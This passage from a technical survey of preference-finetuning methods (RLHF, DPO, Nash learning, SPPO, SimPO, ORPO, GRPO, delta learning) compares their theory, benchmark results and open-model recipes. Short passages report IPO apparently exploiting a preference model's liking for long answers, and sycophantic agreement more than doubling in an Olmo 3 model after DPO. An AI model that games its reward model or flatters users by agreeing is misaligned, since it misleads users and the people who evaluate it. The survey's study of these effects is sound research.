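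The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference model. In an example with κ = 4.6, 95% of users assign a utility of 1 to response W, 0.22 to U and 0 to V. The other 5% assign 1 to V and 0 to the others. U beats V in 70% of comparisons and has a higher average utility, 0.21 compared with 0.05. But V beats W 5.9% of the time, while U beats W only 5.0% of the time. If W appears in the data 100 times as often as either of the others, the reward is fitted mostly to comparisons with W, so V gets a higher reward than U.

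This would do no harm if the policy could write W. But suppose the reference model splits its probability between U and V and almost never writes W, and the KL limit stops the policy from writing W much more often. RLHF and DPO then both train the policy to favour V, the worst of the three.

The two responses in a pair may also depend on each other, as when a recipe pairs the best and worst of several samples. For some ways of choosing pairs, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed κ. Nash learning keeps its guarantee as long as every pair sometimes appears, because it estimates each pair's win rate separately.

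These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the reference model generates the data. Haghtalab, one of those colleagues, has since revisited the question with three other researchers. Their reply, cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), is subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner", so Haghtalab now seems to take a more favourable view.

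### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, so it can represent any pattern of disagreement. With unlimited data, its predictions also don't depend on how often each pair appears. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy:

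maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each is scored by how often people prefer its response to the other's. IPO also maximises a win rate, but against a fixed opponent.

In the example with short, medium and long answers, Nash learning without a KL penalty always produces the short one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to produce it every time. The short answer is best for the first population in the utility table, but for the second its average utility is 6.0, compared with 9.4 for Borda's choice. Nash learning can therefore do worse than Borda for some populations despite its better worst-case guarantee, and in this example it gives 40% of people the answer they like least.

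The equilibrium is a mixture when preferences form a cycle. Suppose annotators rank a formal, a friendly and a funny answer as follows:

- 36% prefer formal to friendly to funny.
- 32% prefer friendly to funny to formal.
- 32% prefer funny to formal to friendly.

The formal answer then beats the friendly one 68% of the time, the friendly one beats the funny one 68%, and the funny one beats the formal one 64%. A model that always gave the same answer would lose most comparisons with one of the others. The Nash equilibrium is to give the formal answer 36% of the time, the friendly one 28% and the funny one 36%. This mix wins exactly half of its comparisons with each answer.

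Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning suits diverse preferences better. Maximising a fitted reward would always produce the formal answer, and a small change in group sizes could switch the policy entirely to another answer. But this contrast requires almost no KL penalty, because the fitted rewards here are only 0.05, 0 and −0.05. If the reference model writes each answer a third of the time, RLHF gives the formal answer 35% of the time at β = 1, 52% at β = 0.1, and 99% only near β = 0.01.

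*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found preference cycles in both human feedback and labels from language models. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), cycles arise with high probability under one standard type of random-choice model. Neither finding shows how much ignoring cycles hurts a policy in practice.

### Finding the equilibrium

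A policy that always trains against its current self can keep circling the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply to a player who favours rock is paper, then scissors, then rock again. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, avoids this by training against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. For each prompt, the policy writes one response y and the mixture writes another, y′. The update changes log π(y|x) in proportion to

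P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Training needs prompts, fresh samples and the preference model, but no critic. In an idealised version with exact updates and a separate probability for each response, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With τ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.08 after 10,000 steps.

In Munos and colleagues' experiments, the models summarised Reddit posts and PaLM 2 judged the results. The best of six mixture settings for Nash-MD beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, and the other five won between 28% and 56%. A model trained only against the SFT model won 15%. They hadn't tuned the methods carefully, and they say the tests weren't meant to show that either approach is superior. Zeng and colleagues also object that Nash learning is a harder optimisation problem, because the policy must do well against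 an opponent that is also being optimised.

### Self-play with SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn the search for an equilibrium into a few rounds of regression. In each round of SPPO, the current policy π_t writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates each response's win rate against the others. The new policy π then minimises

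(log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(P(y beats π_t) − 1/2))².

With η = 1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of 0.2 and should become 1.22 times as likely, while one that wins 30% should become 0.82 times as likely. Because each response has its own target, SPPO explicitly raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, whereas DPO only widens the margin between them.

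A single round of SPPO rewards a high average win rate, as Borda does. If the short, medium and long answers start with equal shares, SPPO with a small η first favours the medium one. The medium answer wins easily against the long one, so its average win rate falls as the long answer becomes rare, and the short answer then overtakes it. SPPO therefore needs repeated rounds to reach the equilibrium.

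Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, each on about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with five responses per prompt. They needed no existing responses or new human labels, because PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, made all the comparisons. For training, they kept only the best and worst response to each prompt. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which started at 17.1%:

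| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

A public model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, on which Wu and colleagues based their set-up, scored 26.4%, so part of SPPO's lead over their own DPO runs may come from how they trained DPO. On MT-Bench, SPPO scored 7.59, barely above the original model's 7.51.

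SPPO's good results probably don't come from getting closer to a Nash equilibrium. SPPO tries to solve a game defined by PairRM's preferences, and an equilibrium policy can't lose to any other policy when PairRM is the judge. Yet when PairRM judged the final models, IPO beat SPPO. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses. If so, SPPO scored better than IPO on the benchmarks partly because it optimised PairRM's preferences less successfully.

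The theory doesn't cover these runs either. It guarantees that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but the released model is the last policy. It also requires η to shrink as the number of rounds grows, and the experiments used η = 1,000. At that value, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 100, so it would have to become about 10⁴³ times as likely. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half can't become that much more likely, so training must stop far short of its targets.

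### Later variants and objections

The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, another 2024 method, departs even further from its theory. According to Wu and colleagues, it has GPT-4 score each response and then trains on the resulting pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, which makes it essentially iterative DPO. A single score per response can't represent a cycle of preferences, so this version removes the main reason for using a preference model.

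Several later papers try to fix problems with self-play. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's targets are uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train against several opponents because they argue that a single opponent can't capture the full range of preferences. They report consistent gains over earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has the two players move in turn, so the second player sees the first player's response and tries to write a better one.

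None of these changes makes the preference model more reliable. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that Nash methods optimise win rates under a fixed preference model, which remains vulnerable to over-optimisation.

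## Which differences show up in controlled comparisons and published training recipes?

Most published win rates for preference finetuning methods come from papers that introduce one method and use the others as baselines. Meng and colleagues warn that earlier research may have tuned such baselines too little, and found that each method needs its own learning rate. A controlled comparison trains all methods on the same models and data, with the same code. Such comparisons mostly find small differences between loss functions for preference pairs, but their results for SimPO and ORPO conflict.

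### Do any variants beat DPO?

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, in about 240 runs. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, while SFT used the dataset's solutions. The main measure was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

At 1.5 billion parameters, Li compared DPO with 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each. These are some of the results:

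| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. With 19 tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, about one method would look different from DPO by luck. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. By this standard, no variant beat DPO, and only SimPO did worse.

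This doesn't show that the variants are equal. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With that much noise and the stricter threshold, a standard power calculation gives about 7 or 8 points as the smallest difference that five seeds would detect 80% of the time. Li puts it at one point. ORPO's advantage could well be real, since its 95% confidence interval without the correction runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points.

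A bug also gave every run the same order of training data regardless of seed, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. Identical runs should also have identical accuracy, but Li reports some variation in accuracy for every loss function, which is hard to reconcile with the identical training losses. After fixing the bug, Li reran five methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, so SimPO's deficit at this size doesn't depend on the bug.

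The differences were also specific to GSM8K. Five offline and online methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder problems. Each trained model's average across three general reasoning benchmarks was within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

### SimPO's rise from last place to first

At 7 billion parameters the order changed, and SimPO came first:

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
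|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Strict scoring counts an answer only if the model writes it in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring accepts other formats. With flexible scoring, SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods at 7B and DPO comes first. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal. Format matters more at 3B, where the starting model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict. SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the flexible score, to between 41% and 44%, so these runs made the 3B model worse at producing right answers.

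The 7B comparison also effectively has one run per method, because the repeated runs for SFT, DPO and SimPO gave identical results. SimPO leads DPO by 26 test problems. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it, but LoRA and full finetuning gave similar results at 3B.

SimPO's settings are a more serious concern. Li writes that each variant used its published defaults, but the configuration sets SimPO's β to 0.1, the usual value for DPO. Meng and colleagues searched values between 2 and 2.5. DPO's β can't carry over to SimPO because SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, which makes the gaps between responses much smaller.

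SimPO's gradient weights each pair by σ(γ − β(a_w − a_l)), where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. With Li's β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the weight is 0.62 when the two averages are equal and 0.60 when the chosen response's average is higher by 1, which makes its typical token 2.7 times as likely as the rejected response's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the same change lowers the weight from 0.73 to 0.27. Li's settings therefore give almost the same weight to pairs the model has already separated as to pairs it gets wrong. This is close to unlikelihood training, which led a summariser to repeat "when" dozens of times.

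*ξ-DPO* (2026) similarly explains that SimPO is so sensitive to β because β sets both the size of the gradients and how far training neglects pairs that are already well separated. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends SimPO partly because it is robust to its settings, and suggests β = 1 or 1.5 with γ of about 1.2. The two papers can both be right if SimPO tolerates small changes around a sensible β but not a β ten or twenty times too small. This would explain SimPO's poor results in Li's smaller models, but not why the 7B model did well with the same β. Li reports no SimPO runs with a β of 2.

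### What changes when every method is tuned?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses separately, searching over at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B, first with SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and then with preference finetuning on UltraFeedback.

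They sorted the losses into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise: they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Cal-DPO, NCA, APO-Zero and ASFT are what they call pointwise, and also push each response's score towards a target or in a fixed direction. On the 8B model, the pairwise losses did better on Arena-Hard:

| Pairwise | Score | Pointwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
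| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

The margins of error, about two points, are too wide to rank the four pairwise losses. The split between the groups is clearer. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four methods from eight picks the best four, so p = 1/70 = 0.014, assuming the team chose the grouping before seeing the results. Mistral-7B showed the same split, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

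The results were mixed for the 3B model. In summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, did best.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that training with a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, even when the responses are already in the right order. If the scores of both responses rise by 1, a pointwise loss changes, but a pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. The researchers argue that this hurts pointwise losses most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither kind of loss works well on very hard ones. The explanation fits their results, but they classified the tasks as easy or hard partly by those results.

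Their tests of ORPO, with and without the SFT term in its loss, help to explain why other studies disagree about it. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8B model, trained only on UltraFeedback:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO from the base model, with its SFT term | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
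| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

ORPO therefore matches DPO when used the same way. Adding and tuning a β, which the original ORPO lacks, raised its win rate by a further 3.5 points in the experiments that included UltraChat. With SFT on only 5% to 10% of UltraChat, all the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the whole dataset.

### Why the rankings conflict

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods. Set beside the other two studies, their scores give SimPO and ORPO very different positions relative to DPO:

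| Study and model | Measure | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.8% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Li, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, strict | 83.9% | 85.8% | – |
| Li, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, flexible | 85.0% | 81.0% | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Sinha and colleagues, Llama 3B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Qwen 4B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

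In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, ORPO lowered the Llama model's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12. A drop that large looks like a training failure. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO and got it to match DPO on a larger Llama model, so the drop is poor evidence against the ORPO loss in general.

The task also affects how much it helps to imitate the chosen response. In Li's experiment, the chosen response is typically a correct solution, so making it more likely helps in itself. ORPO and DPOP, the two variants with the highest averages, both include a term that keeps the chosen response likely. ORPO's 53.9% is almost the same as the 54.4% from SFT alone. On UltraFeedback, the chosen response is only the better of two answers, so imitating it helps less.

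Across the studies, no pairwise loss consistently outperforms tuned DPO. In Li's untuned comparison, most variants were also within a few points of DPO. Large gaps appear mainly when a method uses another method's β or adds an SFT term to a model that has already had SFT.

### How do preference losses compare with reinforcement learning?

The first large comparisons were between DPO and PPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024) among the studies that showed the limits of offline methods compared with RLHF. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that PPO can slightly outperform DPO on several benchmarks and that larger reward models help. Other work from 2024 compared reinforcement learning methods with each other and found that REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, could beat PPO.

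Spangher and colleagues tested at least 16 methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in more than 3,500 training runs. For each method, they tried three values for each of three settings. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and responding to the dialogue prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The best-performing methods, which did not include PPO, were IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and best-of-n finetuning.

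Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, which collected new preferences during training, so their result doesn't show whether offline DPO matches reinforcement learning. The result is consistent with the close relationship between online DPO and GRPO. The ranking within the top group is uncertain because they measured win rates on only 200 prompts and estimate that their judge was right 70% of the time. If the judge's errors are random, a model that truly wins 60% of comparisons would appear to win 54%, and the sampling error on 200 prompts is about 3.5 points.

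Li compared offline DPO with online GRPO more directly. At 1.5B, a version of GRPO with a token-level loss scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. The GRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours, and the DPO run took 0.33. At 0.5B, GRPO scored slightly lower than DPO (32.5% against 34.0%) and used far more compute. Li thinks the smaller model generated too few correct solutions to learn from. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models.

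Li argues that GRPO's lead at 1.5B partly contradicts the claim in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is a form of DPO. But that claim applies to the two losses when both are computed on the same fresh responses, and Li trained DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The lead is therefore better evidence that fresh samples help than that the claim is wrong.

Two other versions of GRPO did much worse at 1.5B, scoring 39.6% and 5.2%. The second clipped 73% to 85% of its updates and had invalid KL values, so it was probably a failed configuration. At least in these runs, a bad choice of loss or settings for an online method lowered the score by more than the gap between online and offline training.

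### What do overall scores miss?

Two policies with the same win rate can behave differently. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. A larger Llama model then judged the answers on separate criteria. People checked a sample of 1,920 answers and agreed with 98.4% of its safety judgements.

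On prompts like those in training, all four methods were about equally factual. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual, and DPO and PPO were the safest. PPO best balanced brief answers with what Janiak and colleagues call proactivity, offering a harmless alternative when refusing a request. ORPO's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts. However, the team started ORPO from a model that had already had SFT, and they describe its loss as including the SFT term. That combination performed worst in the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

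All the methods scored similarly on an overall measure of diversity. On one of its three components, which compares the meanings of 16 answers to the same prompt, preference-finetuned models generally gave less varied answers than SFT models. This was true of both PPO and DPO, so switching between them is unlikely to restore the lost variety.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could identify the preferred response from a model's hidden vectors. They gave the classifier the difference between the vector at the end of the chosen response and the one at the end of the rejected response. The classifier did better after KTO and GRPO training than it did on the starting model, and about the same after PPO and SimPO. In the Llama and Qwen models, it did worse after DPO and ORPO.

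A lower score on this test doesn't mean a worse model. DPO lowered the classifier's accuracy for two models but slightly raised both models' MT-Bench scores, from 6.33 to 6.45 and from 7.35 to 7.39. The methods also used different versions of UltraFeedback, so the data may account for part of the difference between them. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to loss aversion, which they describe as extra weight on bad responses, but KTO's default weights don't add any.

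### Which methods do open models use?

Developers of open models usually combine several methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained both its Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) model families with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for example to a maths problem. DPO comes before RLVR because it takes less compute than online training and also works where no program can check the answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), citing the Olmo team, adds that DPO gives RLVR a better starting point than SFT alone.

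For Tülu 3, the developers collected responses from their own SFT model and from a range of other models, and had GPT-4o judge them. They used a length-normalised version of DPO:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))/|y_w| − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))/|y_l|).

This loss keeps the reference model, which SimPO drops. But like SimPO, it divides by length, so the derivation from RLHF no longer holds unless both responses are equally long. The developers chose it because it worked better in their tests.

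Two other open models from 2025 were trained with preference finetuning and no later RLVR stage. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). It used Tülu 3's preference data for ordinary answers, and for answers with written-out reasoning it paired responses from Qwen3-32B (chosen) with responses from Qwen3-0.6B (rejected). Gorbatovski and colleagues included one version of APO among the pointwise losses they tested, and found no clear disadvantage at 3 billion parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus with QRPO, which learns from scores instead of pairs. The scores came from a reward model or, for controversial topics, from an AI judge using a written charter.

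*Rufus-Air* (2026), one of the newest open recipes, ends with online reinforcement learning against a reward model for open-ended questions whose answers no program can check. The developers took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but left out its responses and human labels. The policy wrote new responses, and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored them. To discourage long answers, the developers reduced positive scores for overlong responses.

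They also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, which cover more varied tasks. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They attribute this to the reward model, which couldn't reliably score answers to these harder prompts.

### Can the larger model's answer simply count as better?

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a cheaper way to label pairs, called delta learning. Two models answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as chosen. This needs no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which despite its title studies DPO, describes the data for Olmo 3's DPO stage:

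| Pairs | Responses | How the chosen response was picked |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | The larger model's response |
| 125,000 | Various models | A GPT judge |
| 10,000 | Conversations with several turns | Synthetic pairs |

The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can learn from pairs even when the chosen response is weak. SFT on a weak response pulls the model towards it. DPO only trains the model to move in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, which may lead it to responses better than both. In the politeness example, comparing A with B also made the better C more likely.

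The risk is that the larger and the smaller model differ in other ways too. Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single feature of style, such as bullet points, would predict the label. If the larger model uses the feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, the accuracy is

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

If the shares are 80% and 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair comes from the same two models. The overall shares can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in maths answers and the smaller one uses more in letters, the shares may be equal overall, but bullet points still predict the label within each type of prompt. With many models in the data, responses from a model that uses more bullet points are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points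 predict the label less well.

To test this, Curci and colleagues took a dataset in which many models had written the responses and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of a single larger and a single smaller model. They then trained OLMo2-1B, for which the original data had been designed, on each version with length-normalised DPO:

| Training data | Average score on four benchmarks |
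|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 38.8% |
| Many models, AI judge | 43.6% |
| Single pairs of models, average of several pairs | 38.6% |

They also trained six models from other families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three either stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data. Other pairs, including the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B pair used for half of Olmo 3's data, gave somewhat better results on average, but still much worse than the original data. During training, the policies ranked the single-pair data more accurately and with larger margins, as expected if they had learned an easy shortcut.

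The main comparison changes both the number of models supplying responses and the judge, so Curci and colleagues also tried using responses from more models while still choosing by model size, with no judge. This recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. Variety therefore seems to matter by itself, and the judge or the particular models in the original dataset may account for the rest of the loss.

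These results conflict less with Olmo 3 than they seem to, because its developers mixed delta pairs with judged ones and, according to Curci and colleagues, found the two complementary. But delta pairs may also pass on unwanted behaviors. In the study of Olmo 3's data, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user says) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Training on only the judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the delta pairs.

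### What closed laboratories leave out

OpenAI described InstructGPT's data, losses and labellers in detail in 2022. Leading closed laboratories now generally mention human feedback and reinforcement learning only in broad terms in the documents they publish with their models. Readers can't learn from these documents which preference loss the developers used, if any, which models generated the responses, how much of the labelling people did, or in what order the stages ran. They can't infer these details from benchmark scores either, because different methods can reach similar scores. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the most capable models were trained with the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.
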